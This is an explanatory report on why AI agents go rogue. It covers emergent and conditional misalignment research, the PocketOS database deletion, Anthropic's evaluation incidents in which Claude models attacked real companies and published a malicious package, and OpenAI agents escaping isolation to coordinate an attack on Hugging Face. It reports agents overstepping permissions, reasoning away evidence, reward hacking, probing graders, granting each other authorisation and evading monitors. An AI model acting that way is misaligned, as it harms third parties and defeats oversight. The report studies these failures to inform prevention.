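The deletion bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made it hard to reproduce. Meanwhile, a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic does not describe any unauthorised actions, so on this evidence the agent became worse at its work but did not go rogue. However, the same bug could delete an agent's reasoning about why it should leave a folder alone.

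Sometimes a fault can't be traced to a single release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit also appeared in OpenAI's Codex agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for a "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured creature metaphors that then spread to the models' general behaviour. Going back one version would not have fixed this, because the previous version had the habit too.

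### Emergent misalignment

Unlike the harmless goblins, some side effects of training are serious. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow, flawed task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training it a little further on specialised examples. They used 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had a security hole. The users in the examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and advocated wiping out humanity. Versions trained on secure code did not do this.

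*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the often-quoted misalignment rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the original researchers chose afterwards for their interesting answers. A fairer estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and in a model rewarded for wrong answers without being shown any examples. The researchers think a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during its original training, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to fit the bad examples, and the character's other habits come with it. As evidence, they found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona", that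 grew stronger in the misaligned models. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

Wang and colleagues found that training on another 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment they could measure. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of retraining can hide misalignment. Some models still misbehaved after 10,000 benign examples when a prompt contained cues from the insecure-code training. In a related experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 25.0% of the time when the system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string.

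This matters especially for coding agents, whose context is full of code. A developer could test a model with ordinary questions, find no problems and then deploy it in the one setting that triggers the bad behaviour.

It is much less clear how many models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They could usually avoid it by stopping training early, when the models had learned 93% of the intended task on average. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and saw no clear relationship with model size. But their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so this doesn't contradict a threshold above 200 billion.

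Domingues and colleagues scored each model's average change from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible). Scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two newest models. Qwen's unusual design may have made their training method less effective. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception, so a low average can hide a large change in one behaviour.

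*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reasons for more scepticism. It reports that misalignment was highly sensitive to minor features of the training data, and that an apparently instant repair was largely due to the length of the example answers.

Most of this research measures what models write, not what agents do. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) is an exception. It trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B on made-up records of tool use, then tested it in a simulated scenario where it could leak information. The original model leaked information 4.6% of the time. Training on records that included harmful behaviour raised this to about 24%, and filtering the records made no meaningful difference. Even records generated to be benign raised it to 15.5%. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that training on benign tasks, such as navigating websites,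 made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. This is a loss of caution more than a new malicious tendency, but an operator could cause it by fine-tuning an agent on ordinary work.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's trading failure on 1 August 2012 shows why reversing an update can make things worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

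Knight's software split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. The software still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the order flag that had once activated that function. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time from 27 July. A technician missed the last of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

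On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter was gone.

Meanwhile, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. They had reason to suspect it, since it was the most recent change. But incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg as well.

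In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. It was left with about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others short. It lost more than $460 million, though Snyk gives the figure as $440 million.

Knight removed the new code and restored the old software, which had been harmless only while no orders carried the flag. Orders were now carrying it. Even a successful rollback would have left Knight with the unwanted shares, because reversing an update does not reverse actions the software has already completed.

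An operator who restores last month's version of an agent may leave it with this month's saved notes, tools and half-edited files. If the newer version saved its notes in a different format, the older one could misread them.

### Staged release and version pinning

In a staged release, a developer gives an update to a small group first and extends it if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from failures that appear quickly and often, but it can miss others. Knight released its code in stages, but the programme that used the flag had not started, so the missed server caused no visible problems for several days. OpenAI's trial group liked the sycophantic model. Anthropic also released its 2025 changes to small groups first, but its measurements were too noisy for it to detect the faults. A staged release can also miss a bug that appears only under an unusual condition, such as when a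 session is left idle for more than an hour.

Version pinning means using a named version of a model until the operator chooses to switch. It protects against new weights, but usually not against changes elsewhere. An operator who had pinned Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could still have had requests sent to the wrong servers. Keeping the same model in Claude Code would not have prevented the 2026 deletion bug, because the bug was in the harness. An operator can also pin the harness and tools and run an open model on their own servers, but the websites and documents the agent reads will still change.

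Pinning also preserves old faults. An operator who stayed on Opus 4.8, for example, would have missed Opus 5's better resistance to prompt injection.

After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems, which could catch changes that nobody thought of as updates. In 2026 it added broader tests for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, along with longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the agent less capable. An operator can also rerun a fixed set of its own tasks every day, whether or not a supplier has announced a change. That should reveal a large drop in quality, but it can miss rare actions. If the agent takes an action once in a thousand tasks, the operator would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

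## Agents that act on false beliefs

When an agent goes rogue without an attacker or a recent change, it is often acting on a false belief. It may guess a fact it could have looked up, misread what a tool returned, or interpret evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. An operator can guard against guesses by requiring the agent to check the facts before it deletes anything, and a simple program can recheck a number the agent has copied from a table. An agent that reinterprets good evidence to suit its task is harder to fix, because giving it more evidence may not help.

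### A guess at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. It was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, relies largely on the account of PocketOS's chief executive, Jeremy Crane. The agent's login details did not match the system it was trying to use, and it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

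The agent deleted the volume using an access token that PocketOS had issued for another purpose. Crane says that tokens for Railway's command-line tool have "blanket permissions" across all environments, so even a token meant for a minor job could delete live data. Railway's interface did not require a person to confirm the deletion, and nobody could have intervened in the nine seconds it took. The volume contained the production database, which customers were using, and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

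The agent had assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. The guess had some basis, since staging environments exist so that mistakes there do no harm. But the agent could easily have read Railway's documentation or asked before risking so much damage.

Accounts of the recovery differ. Crane says that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup and that its customers still faced "significant" gaps. Sarah Bedell, who works in marketing at Railway, told Chandler that Railway keeps disaster backups, that it had restored the data, and that the matter was resolved after Crane contacted Railway's chief executive directly. Both accounts could be true if PocketOS first used the old backup and Railway recovered the newer data later, but neither establishes that all the data was recovered.

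Crane and Railway also disagree about who was at fault. Crane mostly blames Railway's design. Bedell blames a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and used it to call an old interface, which lacked the delay that Railway applies to deletions elsewhere. Railway has since added the delay to that interface.

### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

The agent later sent Crane an apparent confession, writing that it had "guessed" that the deletion would be limited to staging and had not read Railway's documentation. It also quoted its own rules, which prohibited running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them.

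A log of the session would show whether the agent had opened the documentation, but it couldn't confirm that a guess about staging led to the deletion. When a model answers a question like Crane's, it has the record of the session in its context and produces an explanation that fits the record. A person might do much the same, but would remember at least some of what they were thinking. It is unclear how much access a model has to whatever produced its earlier output.

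The agent's confession about the rules is less exact than it sounds. The agent said it had broken a rule about git, a tool for tracking versions of code, but it had deleted the volume through Railway's interface. Read literally, the rule did not cover that deletion, although its purpose obviously did.

Researchers have also found that a model's account of itself depends heavily on how they ask. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes an experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company during a test. The researchers stopped a copy of the run partway through and asked the model whether it was authorised to access the company's system. It said yes 75% of the time. With nothing else changed, they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it extended to a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time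 that the authorisation did not extend that far.

### Misread outputs

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, studied 170 failed agent runs and marked the first failure in each that the agent did not recover from. In 52 runs (31%), that failure was misreading the output of a tool or another agent. In 17 (10%), it was inventing, altering or leaving out information. One AI shop assistant reported "11 available T-shirt options" when the product data it had just received gave a different count. Geoffrey Fowler's agent made the same kind of mistake when it missed the minus sign in an internet price.

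Invented or missing information caused 2.6% of the failures in a set of retail tasks and 17.8% in a mixed set of other agents' runs. Some of the runs used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Most of the agents failed at their tasks without doing anything unauthorised. Still, misreading was three times as common as invention, although "hallucination" gets more attention. Giving an agent access to the right data therefore doesn't guarantee that it will read the data correctly.

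### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The probability that it gets 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of such runs would contain at least one error. At 99.9% per step, about 90% of runs would be free of errors. But agents now work for much longer than 100 steps. One run in Anthropic's assessment lasted 1,881 actions, and at 99.9% per action, only about 15% of runs that long would be free of errors.

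This calculation leaves out agents' ability to recover from errors, though it is often used to argue that long tasks are hopeless for them. In one run that Barke and colleagues describe, a coordinating agent recovered from an early failure by moving the work from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. Their 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, contained 295 failures, or nearly seven per run.

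An agent's errors are not independent, because everything it writes goes back into its context. A false belief at step 10 becomes a premise at step 11. Chandler mentions a Claude Code agent, used by the developer Alexey Grigorev, that created duplicates by mistake and then deleted the production database of his course platform while trying to remove the duplicates.

When errors cluster like this, the 37% figure underestimates the share of error-free runs and doesn't show how many errors the other runs contain. If an agent averages one error per 100-step run and the errors are independent, 63% of runs contain an error, and most of those contain only one or two. If the same number of errors is concentrated in 10% of runs, those runs average ten errors each, because the agent acts on the same mistake again and again.

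### Four attacks on real systems

The best-documented cases of agents acting on false beliefs come from Anthropic's tests. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

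The search had missed some runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but a separate Claude-based monitor would probably have missed the worst of the four, because it accepted the agent's stated reasoning and concluded that nothing was wrong.

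All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic also didn't specify in the prompts which systems were part of the exercise.

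| Model | Why it went beyond the intended target | How it described the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It saw a way to plant software that the fictional company would install | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't get the flag from the intended target | Real, but part of the exercise | In the most closely studied run, the company's system stopped responding |
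| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Other competitors' targets in a sealed copy of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Part of the exercise | It reached its limit on output |

In the most alarming run, Mythos 5 found a document saying that people at the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package, which did not exist on PyPI, the public site where most Python software is published. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

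PyPI removed the package within the hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely test new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used these to get into the company's live database.

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one. The model found the real company's website, downloaded its users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. In all four runs of the exercise, the model mistook the same company for the target.

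### Biased reasoning

Anthropic identified two problems in these runs. One is what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is already doing.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". In its next action, it noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It based this on not recognising the certificates securing its connections and on the systems giving the year as 2026, but the certificates were genuine and the year was correct. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

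The researchers tested whether the model could read this evidence properly by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as a sign of a real system for about 1% of its actions. For 72% it treated the output as part of the simulation, and for the rest it ignored the question. The comparison slightly favours the copies, because they were asked directly whether each output looked real, but this can hardly explain all of such a large gap.

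The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400, even though the evidence had been growing stronger all that time. A single early conclusion can affect the rest of a run in this way, so that all the later errors depend on it.

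The internal research model was more careful, spending about 50,000 tokens (units of text slightly shorter than a word) reasoning about whether the internet it had reached was real. Some of the evidence was mixed. For example, one reply came back implausibly fast for a real connection. But separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When the researchers later asked the model whether it had been biased, it at least partly admitted that it had every time.

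Anthropic also looked for signs that the models privately doubted what they wrote. Using tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, it found a signal of "this is real" in 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated. These tools can make things up, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. If it held up, the problem would be worse than bias, because a model that suspects the truth and writes the opposite isn't acting on a false belief.

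Anthropic found no single cause. Many of its training exercises take place in simulations, which may teach models to assume they are in one when unsure. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other skipped these exercises and was penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version more usable and Anthropic chose it, but the company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison, the released model averaged 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, and a version trained on more of these exercises averaged 2.8.

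### Recklessness

Anthropic's other diagnosis is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. A model can be reckless without being mistaken about the facts. Opus 4.7, for example, knew that the company it was attacking was real.

The researchers used resampling to separate the two problems. They took the transcript up to a chosen point, edited the evidence the model had just seen, and ran the model from there many times to see whether its behaviour changed. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have stopped the attack.

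Adding realistic evidence just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Mythos 5 still went outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, much as before. It stopped trying to upload to the real PyPI only when the researchers inserted a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

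Opus 4.7 responded instead to information about whether it had permission. A record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference, because the model already accepted that the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of runs in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was reading. A firm instruction from the user reduced the share to zero. In the original runs, the model had hardly considered whether anyone had given it permission.

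In a further experiment, researchers tested how quickly an instruction loses its effect by reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% of the time after one more turn of its own activity, and 40% of the time after three turns. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It is direct evidence that what an agent has just been doing strongly affects what it does next, so its steps should not be treated as independent.

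### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as intended. The models had been told they were offline, so they mistook real systems for simulated ones, arguably with good reason. Anthropic was also cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company.

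In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied on Claude's stated beliefs to make such strong claims about its actual beliefs. The experiments on Mythos 5 had shown that changing the stated belief often left the behaviour unchanged, so the belief could not have been the whole cause.

The internal model stopped in the original run, but when the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But if a model that continues once is likely to keep continuing, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

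Anthropic's first explanation, that this was an operational failure, was more incomplete than false. None of this would have happened if someone had checked the connection. When the researchers gave the internal model a working way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, the model used it every time, soon after its target had disappeared. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times but couldn't.

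### Replications and independent checks

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82%. The rates were 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and 21% and 22% for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and the newer models have not clearly improved on the ones before it.

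These rates are hard to apply to ordinary use because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often agents face such impossible tasks in practice. In every harmful run, the model expressed a belief that something about the situation was fake, and this time it was right. In resampling, a model that starts partway through another run may simply continue the harmful behaviour it finds there. Language models classified most of the results, and Anthropic could not check them all by hand. It has studied the fourth incident only briefly.

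METR signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate from that investigation and much more limited. It relies solely on Anthropic's August risk report, so it is not independent evidence about the incidents.

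Better outside evidence comes from the British tests in which Mythos 5 pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model frequently gave invalid reasons for treating the people it was targeting as simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigation found similar results in models from other companies.

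This makes it less likely that the problem came from something peculiar to Irregular's exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, because Mythos 5's behaviour depended little on whether it said it was in one.

### Consistent and erratic errors

Statisticians divide error into bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next. Suppose the correct amount of a bill is $50. An agent that always reports $40 has a bias of $10 and no variance. An agent that reports $40 half the time and $60 the other half is right on average, so all its error is variance. Average squared error, which equals the square of the bias plus the variance, is 100 for both agents. But repeated runs would reveal only the second agent's error, because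 the first agent gives the same wrong answer every time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this division to study how capable models fail. They defined a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. On every task and advanced model they measured, failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several settings the larger, more capable models were more incoherent. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

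One objection is that incoherence measures variance as a share of total error, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. A small model with a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20 has an incoherence of 20%. A larger model with a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 10 has an incoherence of 67%.

The measure is also a poor guide to whether an agent is pursuing a goal. Mythos 5 tried many email services, then phone numbers, then cryptocurrency, all to get one package published. In a rerun, the details would probably vary a great deal while the goal stayed the same. But an agent that misreads the same minus sign every time makes a consistent error without pursuing any goal.

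Anthropic's four incidents contain both kinds of error. The internal research model stopped by luck, but its mistake about the internet was fairly consistent. The researchers replayed its deliberation many times, and in 75% of the replays it wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An operator who ran the deliberation three times and took the majority answer would therefore be wrong about 84% of the time, more often than with a single run.

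## Agents that exceed their permissions to finish a task

Some agents take a step because the task seems to need it, even though they have good reason to know it isn't permitted. That reason might be an instruction, a page that demands a fee, or a doubt in the agent's own written reasoning. Correcting such an agent's facts would not stop it, because it already has the relevant information. One of OpenAI's agents, for example, noted in July 2026 that the attack it was taking part in was "arguably unauthorized". By contrast, an agent that deletes a live database in the belief that it is a test copy would presumably leave it alone if it knew it was live.

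Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning falls somewhere between these two failures, because the model explained away evidence that it could interpret correctly when asked.

### How training can teach it

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. If the grader checks only the result, it also rewards unintended ways of reaching it, a problem called reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known early case, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to keep collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

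Training reinforces cheating most strongly when honest work never succeeds. Suppose a model attempts an impossible task 1,000 times. In 980 attempts it works honestly or admits that it failed, and scores 0. In the other 20 it finds the expected answer in a file it was not supposed to open, and scores 1. Training then strengthens only what the model did in those 20 attempts. If the task had been possible and the model had solved it honestly 600 times, the 20 cheats would have been about 3% of the successes, and training would mostly have strengthened honest work.

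During training at OpenAI, an agent that had to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. In its reasoning, the agent briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then wrote "We just need solve. Fine." During a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the model's later behaviour.

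Reward hacking may also spread to other behaviour. An experimental model that Anthropic trained on real coding environments went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools without being trained to, according to *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an IBTimes UK article about a November 2025 Anthropic paper. This resembles emergent misalignment, except that the model learned to cheat rather than to write insecure code.

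### Tasks with no permitted solution

An agent that has learned to cheat may still behave well while it can make progress honestly. When a task has no permitted solution, the agent can only cheat or fail. If the grader gave no reward for honestly reporting failure, training gave the agent no incentive to do so.

Developers could reward agents for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If such a report earned half a point and a completed task earned one, cheating would have to work more than half the time to earn more on average. But the grader would have to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. If it gave half a point for giving up on any task, a model with a 40% chance of solving a hard one honestly would score higher on average by quitting. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification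 or stopping safely.

The agent also needs a working way to abort its task. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had none, and Anthropic reports that it broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had switched off internet access and communication between agents in many of the training environments. On 12 May one agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and in late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. Over the following weeks, agents repeatedly got out of their isolation.

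On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed an internal service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, which erased the board. The people leading the repair did not know about the board or understand what the messages meant. Cybersecurity tests soon resumed.

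ExploitGym, the test that led to the attack, is a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular software weakness to retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message asking for ideas. Other agents soon found the message, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

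Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning, and describe the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

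On 9 July an agent took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. It was looking for a solution to its task and found nothing useful, but other agents later used the application as a base. On 10 July an agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that had been exposed on the internet. Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers the next day, and by the afternoon most of the traffic on the board was about the attack. About 700 agents took part, running code on dozens of servers and obtaining some private data.

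Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped at the same moment. METR could not find out why but suspects that something outside the agents shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Over the next six days, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI noticed this activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion into its systems, and connected the two events the next day.

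About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model. Almost all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, though OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the tests.

### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI identifies four patterns of misalignment behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

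The evidence for persistence comes from the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task.

Fortune (2026) takes this as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve the hardest tasks. That may be true, but the agents with time to find the board would mostly have been stuck ones anyway, because an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops. Agents that used a very large amount of reasoning were also the main drivers of the incident, and OpenAI found that some pursued riskier strategies the longer they reasoned.

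Many of these tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, according to METR. If the same share applied to the tasks, 270 to 360 of them would be impossible, which is more than the 198 that no model had solved. One explanation is that models had already passed dozens of impossible tasks by some unintended route, since OpenAI's grader checked only the flag.

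Most of the agents discussed in OpenAI's account had already obtained the right flag by cheating, and could have received full marks by submitting it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI was not running such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to find out about it or deceive it.

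These agents therefore also had a false belief, but it was about how OpenAI would mark their work, and knowing the truth would only have let them cheat sooner. They understood their permissions correctly. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. METR found that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was out of scope and unethical.

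OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, by looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there. OpenAI also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The difference matters for prevention, because keeping answers off the internet would hinder an agent searching for them but do little to stop one trying to learn how its work would be scored.

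METR's account also has weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript, which could make its reasoning look better than it was. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model, so the investigators could not rerun it with altered evidence the way Anthropic reran Mythos 5. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source on that.

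### Goals adopted from other agents

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication arose from training some agents to work together on a shared task. Typically, an agent would leave itself a note in an outside system, and another agent would find the note and realise that it could reply.

On the July board, this developed into a division of labour. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the newcomer began assigning work to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Some agents looked for others whose budgets had nearly run out and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the group useful information.

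Agents also accepted permission from each other. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent went ahead, noting with excitement that "GO authorization" had arrived.

Neither agent had the right to authorise an attack on Hugging Face. One agent took another's shortcut as an instruction, which resembles prompt injection except that nobody had planted the text to hijack the agent. Because agents can pick up instructions this way, their behaviour is hard to predict from their assigned tasks alone. OpenAI is now building training exercises to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

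Some agents declined to take part. One saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and concluded that it should not join. Some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. They meant well, but this also exceeded their permissions.

The group also kept to some odd limits. One agent proposed sending a polite email to ask a dataset's owner for access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another replied that it should not contact a real person that way without explicit consent, even though the email was one of the more respectable suggestions on the board.

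OpenAI does not report how many agents declined. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in, so at most about 50 stayed out. The 90% figure excludes agents that saw the board and left early, and some of the agents that joined may have taken part only briefly. But it suggests that relying on individual agents to refuse gave little protection once most of the others had joined.

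### Unintended actions on real websites

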